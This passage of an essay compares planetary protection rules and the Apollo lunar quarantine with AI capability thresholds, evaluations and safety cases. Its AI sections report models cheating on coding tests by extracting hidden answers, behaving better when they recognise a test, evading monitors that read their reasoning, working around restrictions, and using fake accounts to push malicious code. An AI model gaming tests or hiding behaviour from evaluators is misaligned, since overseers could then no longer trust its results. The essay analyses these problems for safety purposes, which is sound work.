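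For a mission to qualify for Category II, its team must show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than minus 28 degrees C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The team has to include possible crashes on other moons in the same system, assume the worst about the angle and speed of impact, and work out how long debris would take to move down through the ice. Heat from the crash does not count unless it opens a path to warmer layers below.

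The figure of minus 28°C is deliberately cautious. In *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds*, Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) start from minus 18°C, the coldest temperature at which anyone has recorded an Earth organism multiplying, and subtract a ten-degree margin. COSPAR prefers temperature to the presence of water as a criterion because some brines stay liquid below minus 40°C but are far too salty for life.

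Suppose an orbiter has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing into a moon, and a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending debris into a warm layer within the relevant period. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, so the mission qualifies for Category II. If the chance that a crash sends debris into the layer is instead 1 in 50, the combined chance is 1 in 5,000 and the mission stays in Category III. Its team must then show that the chance of a *living* organism reaching the warm layer is below 1 in 10,000, which it can do by cleaning the spacecraft. The question about microbes, which caused so much trouble in the old equation, therefore arises only when the chance of debris reaching the layer is too high for Category II.

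A team may be able to justify a less strict category for a mission to Ganymede. *Review of Exchange Processes on Ganymede*, by Grasset, Bunce and colleagues, examined how material might move between the moon's surface and any habitable zones below. COSPAR cites the paper's result that, for a range of impacts, debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice above the temperature limit, which is seven times the period the rule covers. On Europa, water may lie in shallow pockets, and plumes may connect the interior with the surface. COSPAR thinks it would be very difficult to show that the chance of contamination there is below 1 in 10,000, so missions to Europa will probably stay in the strict categories.

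The Ganymede argument has an advantage: it depends on the movement of ice, which scientists can model, and not on the probability of growth. But 1 in 10,000 is a demanding standard for any model. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that scientists have badly misunderstood Ganymede's ice and that, if so, debris from a crash has a 1 in 5 chance of reaching a warm layer within 1,000 years. For a spacecraft that is certain to crash there, that possibility alone contributes a probability of 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

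### Six questions about returned samples

Everything brought back from Mars counts as restricted Earth return and must stay contained. For small bodies and icy worlds, COSPAR decides with six questions, which experts answer according to the "preponderance of scientific evidence":

1. Was there never liquid water in or on the body?
2. Were there never any energy sources that life could use?
3. Was there never enough organic matter, or other usable carbon, to support life?
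4. Since its liquid water disappeared, has the body been hotter than 160 degrees C?
5. Has it received enough radiation to sterilise Earth life?
6. Does equivalent material already reach Earth naturally, for instance in meteorites?

COSPAR requires containment only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain". A single "yes" lifts the requirement.

This reasoning is valid, although it sounds lax. A "yes" to any of the first three questions means life could not have existed on the body. A "yes" to the fourth or fifth means anything once alive there is probably dead, and a "yes" to the sixth means Earth has already been exposed. A world that never had water is not dangerous just because it has plenty of carbon. Uncertainty counts in favour of containment, so an unexplored world starts out restricted.

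The trouble is that the experts need only a preponderance of evidence, which usually means that something is more likely than not. If they are 80 percent sure that a body never had liquid water, and uncertain about everything else, they can release its samples from containment despite a 20 percent chance that they are wrong about the water. Asking six questions also gives them six chances to make such a mistake. If each question had an independent 5 percent chance of producing a false "yes", the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent. Such an error would do harm only if the sample contained something dangerous, but containment is meant to protect against that possibility.

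Two of the questions have a further weakness. Radiation that would sterilise Earth life might not kill organisms that evolved under it. Natural delivery is reassuring only if the meteorites are equivalent to the sample, and a meteorite has usually survived a violent launch, long exposure to space and intense heating on arrival.

Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first suggested restricting all samples from icy worlds. After comments from other scientists, a later paper by Doran and other members of COSPAR's panel applied the six questions to these samples instead, and the 2026 policy does the same. Neveu had meanwhile pointed out that COSPAR's approach was inconsistent, with a numerical limit for contaminating icy worlds but none for bringing unsterilised particles back to Earth. The final policy makes this odder, because a team must show a chance of contamination below 1 in 10,000 to relax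 the protection of an icy moon, but only a preponderance of evidence to relax the protection of Earth from that moon's samples.

### Four missions

A lunar lander bound for 85 degrees south is in Category IIb because the polar zone begins at 79 degrees south. A lander bound for a sunlit site at 75 degrees south would be in Category IIa, but one bound for a permanently shadowed crater at that latitude would be in IIb.

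China's Tianwen-3 is designed to land on Mars and return with rock and soil. It belongs in Category V, restricted, because the six questions do not apply to Mars. *COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Doran and Hedman, 2025) adds that the outward journey of such a mission must normally meet the rules for Category IVb. An Earth microbe that travelled to Mars and back could be mistaken for Martian life, and the sample might then have to stay in containment unnecessarily.

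NASA's Dragonfly will land on Saturn's moon Titan and fly from place to place. As a lander on an icy world, it starts in Category IV. COSPAR cites the Dragonfly team's own analysis as an example that supported a move to Category II. The 1981 team also put Titan missions in Category II, because the surface is around minus 180 degrees C. A cold surface is no longer enough for Category II, because a team now also has to consider whether debris could reach the warmer layers below.

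The hard case is MMX, a Japanese mission to collect samples from Phobos, a moon of Mars. Hardly anyone expects to find life on Phobos, but impacts on Mars have thrown debris onto it, so a sample may include material that would require containment if a spacecraft had collected it on Mars. The European and Japanese space agencies, with support from NASA, studied how likely it was that a sample would contain unsterilised Martian material. They found that the mission could keep the probability below one in a million by, for example, taking 100 grams from the top five centimetres or up to 30 grams from any depth. They also found that Martian meteorites that reached Earth in the past million years were at least a thousand times more likely to carry living microbes than a 100-gram sample from Phobos.

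COSPAR put the outward journey in Category III and the return in Category V, unrestricted. The meteorites supply the one "yes" that the six questions require, and the decision also drew on the finding about careful sampling. That finding makes the decision more convincing than the "yes" alone would, as long as the mission uses one of the sampling methods the finding covers.

A core that a rover drills from a sheltered spot on Mars and seals in a tube is much more likely to contain something still alive than a meteorite that an impact blasted off the planet. The arrival of Martian meteorites on Earth therefore doesn't justify releasing samples collected on Mars.

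### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers sort models by capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework defining which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to set their own thresholds. The table shows the 2025 versions.

| Framework | Areas covered | Example of a threshold | What crossing it requires |
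|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Significant help with such weapons for people with basic technical training | Tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release and, at the "Critical" level, during development |
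| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and models that might evade control | Help with weapons that lets people with modest resources cause severe additional harm | Tighter security, and a safety case before release |
| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Each developer defines its own levels | A judgement that the risks are acceptable before the model goes on the EU market |

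The frameworks agree fairly well about which abilities are dangerous, but they mostly define their thresholds with words such as "significant" and "meaningful", so two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses one. COSPAR's "remote" and "significant" are also vague, but its members apply one list of worlds, whereas each AI developer in effect keeps its own list.

The four frameworks also sort models mainly by what they can do, which corresponds to a spacecraft's target, and less by how they are released, which corresponds to the type of contact. COSPAR puts Mars orbiters and Mars landers in separate categories. Publishing a model's weights resembles landing, because the developer can't take the model back, yet none of the frameworks sets a lower threshold for models whose weights will be public. A developer could borrow this part of COSPAR's scheme without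 new science by requiring more evidence of safety for an open-weight release than for a service it can switch off.

### Who has to prove what

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards for weapons risks. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk, also without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

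In these decisions, as under the icy-worlds rule, doubt led to the stricter class. To leave that class, a mission team has to show a chance below 1 in 10,000 by a method that other scientists can check, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what would count as ruling out the danger. A number as strict as COSPAR's would be hard to justify for AI now, because nobody has an equivalent of the slow movement of ice to base it on. Developers could still say in advance which test results would settle the question.

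This burden of proof applies only once someone looks closely at a model. Until then, the default usually depends on the computing power used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations, but the developer may argue that it does not. The Act makes no such presumption below that threshold, although the European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full new assessment when a model used at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated.

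Computing power is a useful first test because a developer knows it before the model exists, just as a mission team knows its target before launch. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. A small, unfamiliar model is therefore treated much as Pluto was in 1981. Reversing the default for every model, as COSPAR did for every icy world, would be far more expensive, since developers release many models and few spacecraft visit Pluto. Reversing it only for models that perform close to the best ones on general tests, whatever their size, would make more sense.

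### When the classification goes out of date

COSPAR handles new information differently depending on who is at risk. If scientists decide during a sample-return mission that material classed as unrestricted should have been restricted, and the spacecraft cannot guarantee a safe return, the team has to abandon the sample. If the spacecraft has already collected the material, it is not allowed to return to Earth or the Moon. But the new rules for icy worlds do not apply to missions already on their way or in advanced development.

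JUICE, a European spacecraft due to end its mission by crashing on Ganymede, is an example of the second case. In *How the risk of biological contamination could complicate the fate of Europe's Jupiter mission*, Vallat, who works on JUICE, said that a move to Category III would require the team to investigate how it disposes of the spacecraft. The team can no longer clean the spacecraft but can still choose where to crash it, and one possibility was an older highland region with thicker ice.

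A spacecraft gets a new category when scientists learn something about its target, whereas an AI model may need a new class because it has become more capable. Developers and users can give it tools, train it further or let it use more computing power on each problem. Under the EU code, developers should update their risk reports when a model's abilities change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can apply the new class at once. OpenAI, for instance, suspended its long-horizon model when staff found that it was working around its restrictions.

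With open weights, the first classification is the only one the developer can enforce, so the developer has to consider what other people could turn the model into as well as what it can do at release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They found that it still fell short of the "High" level. This was a much better test than examining the model with its safeguards in place. But the researchers could only use the training methods of 2025, and people will still have copies of the model when better methods exist.

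## Checking that the limit has been met

Each mission category sets requirements, and someone must show that the team has met them. No instrument can measure the probability that a lander will contaminate Mars, but a technician can wipe a panel and count what grows from the sample. COSPAR accepts either a calculated probability of contamination or a direct measurement of cleanliness. For example, a team that cannot show its orbiter will stay off the Martian surface for long enough may instead clean it to the lander standard. Technicians measure the bioburden, which is the number of living organisms on or in a spacecraft according to a defined test.

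### Cleaning and heating Viking

NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975, became the model for later missions. Technicians assembled them in clean rooms, wiped them down and sampled them for spores, aiming to keep each lander below 300,000 spores. They then sealed each lander inside a shell called a bioshield and heated both to about 112 degrees C for roughly a day. Dry heat reaches microbes inside components, where wipes can't. The bioshield stayed closed during launch to prevent recontamination.

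Every part had to survive this treatment. The landers' tape recorders used metal tape because ordinary plastic tape would not have withstood the heat. Engineers had to find or develop heat-resistant versions of many other components and test them. By a common estimate, planetary protection took up about a tenth of Viking's budget of roughly $1 billion. NASA also had reason to fear hidden damage, since engineers suspected that heat had weakened some of the Ranger probes NASA had sent to the Moon in the early 1960s. But both Viking landers worked on Mars for years.

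NASA calculated the figure of 30 spores left after heating, because opening the bioshield to count the survivors would have let new microbes in. According to the National Research Council, NASA credited the heating with a 10,000-fold reduction. Teams still count microbes before the treatment and rely on what they know about how well it kills them.

The answer can be only as accurate as that knowledge. Suppose that one spore in a thousand takes ten times as long to kill as the others. Heating that leaves one in 10,000 of the ordinary spores alive would leave about four in ten of the hardy ones. A lander that started with 300,000 spores would end up with about 150 instead of 30, most of them hardy. COSPAR says its figure of 30 allows for hardy organisms, but nobody can check that allowance by counting spores on the finished lander.

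### Four limits for Mars

American advisers used Viking's levels as the standard for later landers in 1992, and COSPAR's current limits descend from them.

| Limit | What it covers | How a team gets its figure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 spores per square metre, on average | Surfaces of any Mars lander | Samples, grown in culture |
| 300,000 spores | The whole surface of the lander | The same samples, scaled up |
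| 500,000 spores | Surfaces, joints between parts, and the inside of materials | The surface count plus an estimate for the rest |
| 30 spores | The surface of a lander that looks for life or lands in a special region, or only the hardware that touches the samples or the region | The earlier count, reduced by the known effect of the treatment |

A lander's surface may carry an average of at most 300 spores per square metre and at most 300,000 spores in total. The average is the stricter limit for landers with less than 1,000 square metres of surface, so a lander with 200 square metres may carry only 60,000 spores on its surface. Above 1,000 square metres, the total is stricter. If the surface carries all 300,000, the limit of 500,000 for the whole lander leaves 200,000 for the joints and the interior.

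COSPAR says these numbers came from a probability-based approach that evolved over the years. An engineer can now apply them without stating any probability. This makes compliance much easier to check, but it also hides the growth value they are based on.

### What the spore test counts

In the standard test, technicians take samples from the spacecraft and heat them to 80 degrees C for 15 minutes, which kills most active microbes but leaves spores alive. The technicians then put the samples on a nutrient jelly at 32 degrees C for 72 hours and count the colonies. Under COSPAR's rules, a "spore" is anything that survives the heat and grows under those conditions.

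Viking's planners chose spores because they are hardy and resist dry heat. A treatment that kills nearly all the spores should kill nearly all the weaker organisms too, so spores are a good indicator of whether sterilisation has worked. They are much less useful for measuring what is on board. The National Research Council reports that culture methods can miss as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population, and expects the standard test to miss most of the heat-resistant organisms on a spacecraft. If it missed 99 in 100 of them, a surface that passed at 300 per square metre would actually carry 30,000.

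The test conditions matter as much as the number of organisms missed. The test finds organisms that grow in air at moderate temperatures and feed on organic matter, whereas Mars is cold and has almost no oxygen. It would miss a microbe that oxygen kills, or one that needs weeks to form a colony, even though that microbe might be better suited to Mars than any the test detects. The count also does not identify the species present, although the probability of growth depends partly on the species.

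Technicians cannot wipe the inside of a circuit board or a block of glue, so teams assume a density of microbes for each such material and multiply it by the material's volume. At an assumed 100 spores per cubic centimetre, 2,000 cubic centimetres would use up the 200,000 spores that the limits leave for the interior. If the true density were ten times higher, the lander would be far over the limit and no surface sample would reveal it.

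For icy worlds such as Europa, COSPAR instead wants teams to identify the "relevant organisms", meaning those that could survive the flight and the conditions at the moon, and multiply in its warmer layers. These organisms are a better thing to count, but COSPAR says methods for finding and killing them still need development. The spore test has lasted partly because any competent laboratory can run it and get a result in a few days.

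### From counts to arguments

NASA asked the National Academies where on Mars it could relax the limits. In *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021), the committee thought NASA could relax them for missions that stay on the surface, or that dig no deeper than a metre where nobody expects ice, provided they keep a safe distance from caves and other openings to the subsurface. Ultraviolet light quickly kills exposed microbes on the Martian surface, so a dirty lander on a dry plain may be less dangerous than a fairly clean one beside a cave.

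A spore count cannot reflect that difference. COSPAR's 2026 policy, citing the 2021 review among other work, allows teams to use an assurance case instead. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A team might argue that its landing site has no ice within reach, that sunlight will kill the microbes on exposed surfaces, and that those sealed inside components will stay there. It would have to support these claims with radar data, laboratory experiments and crash analysis, respectively.

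If the lander might break up on impact, a reviewer can see at once that the claim about sealed components may not hold. But judging an argument takes more expertise than reading a number. The team that writes the argument also wants the mission to fly, and it may persuade a reviewer to accept a weak one, whereas a count of 400 spores per square metre fails however well the team defends it.

### What a run of clean results can prove

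Even a perfect test has a limit that comes from arithmetic. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for small *p* gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were exactly 1 percent, 300 trials would still pass without a failure about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

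The same reasoning explains why nobody confirms the figure of 30 spores by counting. On a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, 30 spores is an average of 0.03 per square metre. Technicians would have to sample 100 square metres and find no spores before they could be 95 percent confident that the average was that low, even if their wipes picked up every spore. The problem is worse for aircraft designers, who would need about 3 billion failure-free flight hours to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, so they rely on analysing the design.

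AI developers are better off in one respect, because they can copy the model they want to test. If each trial takes an hour, 10,000 copies could finish 3 million trials in less than two weeks. But the rule of three also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the situations in which a failure would matter, and AI tests often fall short of both requirements.

### What AI evaluations stand in for

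Developers test models with evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a weapon. Others measure what it tends to do, often by giving it a tempting chance to misbehave, known as a honeypot. Like a spore count, both are substitutes for what developers want to know, which is how the model will act in real use, where it may have opportunities that no one can safely give it in a test.

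A capability score can depend heavily on what evaluators count as success. In June 2026, the AI evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR reported that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

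Running more trials does not necessarily give more evidence. If a model behaves in much the same way each time it meets a given scenario, a developer may learn little more from a million runs based on 100 scenarios than from 100 trials. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3 percent. The trials also cover only scenarios that somebody thought of, and the model may have trained on similar ones. OpenAI had to deal with this last problem in September 2026, when it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards. It clarified which tests it had built after training and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

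Basing the trials on real work can make them more realistic. In the same card, OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. This should give a better idea of how often a model will break rules in ordinary programming. It is less useful for predicting what a model would do with a rare opportunity to cause a catastrophe, because past traffic is unlikely to contain one.

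### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a spore, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as some of their training went on. It calls this reasoning "metagaming" and saw it increase in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is in a test.

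OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its results on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes these similar results as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and keeping the models safe to become harder. That seems right if the newer model was hiding more than its predecessor, but similar scores cannot show whether it was.

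Some direct evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and, by their own account, very tentative experiment that put two Anthropic models in a honeypot where they could cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 percent to 53. Fable 5.2 also did very well on most of a wider set of honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It may have learned to avoid apparent traps more than to avoid cheating.

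Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested by examining its internal workings as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

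Discarding the affected transcripts would not solve this, because the remaining ones may not be typical. A scenario with an obvious chance to seize power probably looks more like a test than a routine request does, so the discarded transcripts could include most of those that matter. The smaller sample is a lesser problem. If 1,000 transcripts were all clean, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, and discarding 43 percent of them would raise that upper bound only to about 0.5 percent.

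Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real opportunities, but recognises 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. It would fail one test in 400 on average. A developer who ran 300 tests would have a nearly even chance of seeing no failures, and in that case would conclude that the rate was below 1 percent.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes good results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models detected the test. The test results fit both explanations, which have opposite implications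 for whether the models are safe to deploy.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case requires a developer to state how much depends on a weak test, though it cannot make the test stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low. It argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. It also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

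Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour in general. It supports this with four narrower claims, and in each it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong claims can together give strong support if they would fail for different reasons. But two of the four rest on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests of the current ones. A model that hid its goals whenever it suspected it was being tested could undermine both.

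In October 2026, METR published a review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

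METR's reason for agreeing will not last. It resembles the 1992 view that Earth microbes could hardly grow on Mars, which reassured people about even a dirty lander. But Mars will stay inhospitable, while developers are working to make their models more capable. If METR is right, the next model could be more dangerous even if Anthropic trains and monitors it just as well.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, METR could say which parts of the argument it accepted and which it did not. It could hardly have done this if Anthropic had published only a test score.

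In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR had much greater access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

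## Quarantine in practice on the Apollo missions

NASA quarantined the astronauts, spacecraft and rocks that came back from the first Moon landings because it could not be sure beforehand that they were harmless. Nobody else has built and run a full quarantine against unknown life, so most of what is known about how well such a quarantine works comes from three missions between 1969 and 1971.

### How a remote danger won money

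In 1962 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, warned of "destructive alien organisms" and recommended quarantining returning crews and samples. NASA took little notice. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, the danger seemed remote and nobody at the agency spoke for the life sciences. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, credits Senator Margaret Chase Smith with changing this by asking NASA about the threat at a budget hearing in April 1963.

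The quarantine building grew out of a February 1964 proposal by engineers in Houston for a clean room, ten feet square, where they could open boxes of lunar samples without contaminating them. That July a conference of federal agencies decided that nobody could rule out life on the Moon, and asked that Earth be protected from the samples as well. The participants thought lunar organisms might kill Earth life directly or outgrow it, as crab grass takes over a lawn.

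Some of these agencies had legal powers. The Public Health Service could keep communicable diseases out of the country, and in 1965 one of its senior officials told NASA that the Service would not let the astronauts back in under the existing recovery plans. NASA then had to persuade Congress to pay for a laboratory. George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, testified in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he said it was one in a billion. Carter notes the tenfold change but does not explain it.

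Congress voted $8.1 million to build the laboratory, about a sixth of one percent of NASA's budget request for the year. Supporters of quarantine had no credible estimate of the risk, but they succeeded because agencies that could delay the landing backed them, the laboratory was cheap next to the rest of Apollo, and no member of Congress wanted to go on record against protecting the Earth.

### What the committee could require

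The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, set up in early 1966, brought together the Public Health Service, the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. The regulators had the word "advisory" removed from the committee's name and wanted final approval over anything that affected containment.

After eighteen months of negotiation, they settled for much less. Under an agreement of August 1967, they could take no action that affected the lunar programme, such as refusing the astronauts entry, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was on the committee, so it could veto any such action. In return, NASA had to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless mission safety required the action. Meltzer thinks NASA could have stretched that exception to cover almost anything.

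The committee still drew up quarantine procedures and had to certify the laboratory, and a public refusal to certify it would have been very awkward for NASA. But the committee was never willing to delay the Moon landing, and its bargaining power depended on that willingness.

### The Lunar Receiving Laboratory

The laboratory in Houston had one isolated area for people and another for samples. Each had sealed walls, floors and ceilings, and air pressure lower than outside, so a leak would draw air in rather than let it out. Filters and incinerators treated the outgoing air. Objects left through two-door cabinets that sterilised them with steam or gas.

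Technicians handled the rocks in glove boxes, which were sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. The first chamber was under vacuum because geologists wanted to keep the samples in something like lunar conditions. The large difference in pressure made the gloves stiff and put them under constant strain, which weakened the barrier protecting people from the samples.

An inspection team reported 140 deficiencies in December 1968. During a month-long rehearsal the following March, every individual laboratory had at least one break in containment. In April David Sencer, the committee's chairman, told NASA's administrator that the regulators could not certify the building without "rather drastic changes", and listed 22 actions.

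NASA put a more forceful manager in charge, and Apollo Explorer reports that the committee granted certification on 5 June. According to Carter, however, the regulators did not inspect again to confirm that NASA had fixed the faults. Instead, the director of each test area signed a certificate that it was ready, and the last signature came less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) reports that the technical staff thought another rehearsal, in June, was as unsatisfactory as the one in March, but the acting director pronounced it a success.

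Nobody tested the building with a live microbe either. John Hodge, who had led the inspection, suggested using the bacterium that causes Q fever, which incapacitates people for several days but seldom kills them. NASA managers objected, and the committee advised against it, because a leak might have made much of Houston ill. The objection was sensible, but it also meant that officials were unwilling to trust the laboratory with a known, treatable disease a few months before it might have to contain unknown ones.

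### Opening the capsule at sea

Apollo 11 returned on 24 July 1969. The main barriers between the Moon dust and the rest of the world were these:

| Stage | Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home | Vacuuming and air filters | The vacuum cleaner worked poorly, and dust clung to surfaces |
| Splashdown | Clean cabin air, disinfectant around the hatch | The capsule vented air during descent, and the crew climbed out at sea |
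| Transfer to the ship | Isolation suits with filters | The suits had salt water inside, so they probably leaked |
| Journey to Houston | Sealed trailer at low pressure | No reported breach |
| Vacuum chamber | Gloves | One burst on 31 July, exposing two technicians |
| Biological laboratory | Autoclave, a steriliser that uses steam | It leaked on 5 August, exposing four more |

The committee had wanted a ship to lift the capsule out of the water unopened. NASA estimated that the load on the crane in a rough sea could reach 44,000 pounds, but the cranes had a limit of 32,000. The cabin would also become dangerously hot without ventilation. A filter that caught 99.9 percent of bacteria would cut the airflow by about 83 percent, and a fan strong enough to compensate would add about 470 pounds to the spacecraft.

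Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, proposed that swimmers attach a filter and a powered fan from outside. NASA rejected this as too dangerous for the swimmers. He thought that venting the capsule made the rest of the quarantine pointless. That seems right for an organism that could live in seawater, but the suits, trailer and laboratory might still have contained one that had infected an astronaut.

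Sencer protested that NASA's plan "violates the concept of containment". Apollo Explorer reports that his committee considered recommending a delay, but decided to require a filter on later missions, and on Apollo 11 only if it would not delay the launch. The committee accepted strict cleaning of the cabin for Apollo 11 instead.

NASA's calculations made this seem more than adequate. Its model predicted that by splashdown the filters would have removed all but 10⁻⁹⁰ percent of the particles in the cabin air, which is effectively all of them. But the model covered only floating dust. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin found that lunar dust stuck to whatever it touched, and the committee had given little weight to dust on surfaces in its analysis. Ord and colleagues warned about this kind of modelling error.

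The crew put on isolation suits inside the capsule, climbed into a raft, and scrubbed down with bleach before a helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier Hornet. There they moved into the quarantine trailer, a converted holiday caravan. NASA kept President Nixon away until the crew were sealed inside, with a helicopter ready to take him off the ship if the trailer leaked.

### Breaches in the laboratory

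On 25 July a photo technician picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found black dust all over his hand. He was already in quarantine, so he remained there after a five-minute shower.

The glove burst after several days of warning signs. Technicians could not hold the pressure steady in the vacuum chamber and noticed small tears in the outer layer of one glove. When the leak did not worsen, they opened the first box of rocks. They later slipped a second glove over the torn one and taped the two together at the wrists. Within days the glove ruptured between the thumb and forefinger. Air rushed into the chamber, as designed, but two technicians had to go into quarantine.

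After the autoclave leak, Time's *Space* reported that there had been ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and that 23 people were now living in the crowded quarters. They were the six exposed technicians, the three astronauts, the doctor and engineer who had shared the astronauts' trailer, and twelve support staff who had moved in on purpose.

A larger accident happened during the Apollo 12 quarantine. On 2 December 1969, a cut glove exposed eleven people, who joined the crew in quarantine. According to the National Research Council, some other exposed people got away before the guards arrived.

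### Tests and the rule for release

The astronauts were to stay in isolation for 21 days from their first exposure to lunar material. NASA and the regulators would then jointly release them if nobody showed signs of an unfamiliar infection and the test organisms were unharmed. Otherwise they could extend the quarantine. The samples had to stay in quarantine through the full set of biological tests, which NASA expected to take 50 to 80 days.

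Biologists planned to use about 1.2 kilograms of lunar material, roughly 5 percent of the expected haul. They tried to grow microbes from it with and without oxygen, and exposed plants, eggs, tissue cultures and animals to it, including mice, fish and cockroaches. To save material, the committee had decided in 1967 to look only for infectious organisms and not for life in general. This made the tests better suited to finding a disease than the other danger the 1964 conference had described, an organism that harmed nothing directly but outgrew everything else. The cultures might have revealed such an organism if it could grow in the conditions provided.

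The committee cleared the crew for release at 1 a.m. on 11 August, but they left at 9 p.m. on 10 August. It asked doctors to keep monitoring them until the sample tests were finished. Apollo Explorer describes their medical results as completely uneventful. But if a test animal had fallen ill in late August, the astronauts would already have been through crowds in several cities. The astronauts had breathed lunar dust, yet they left quarantine about a month before the samples, which scientists elsewhere began to receive on 12 September.

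### Degroot's study

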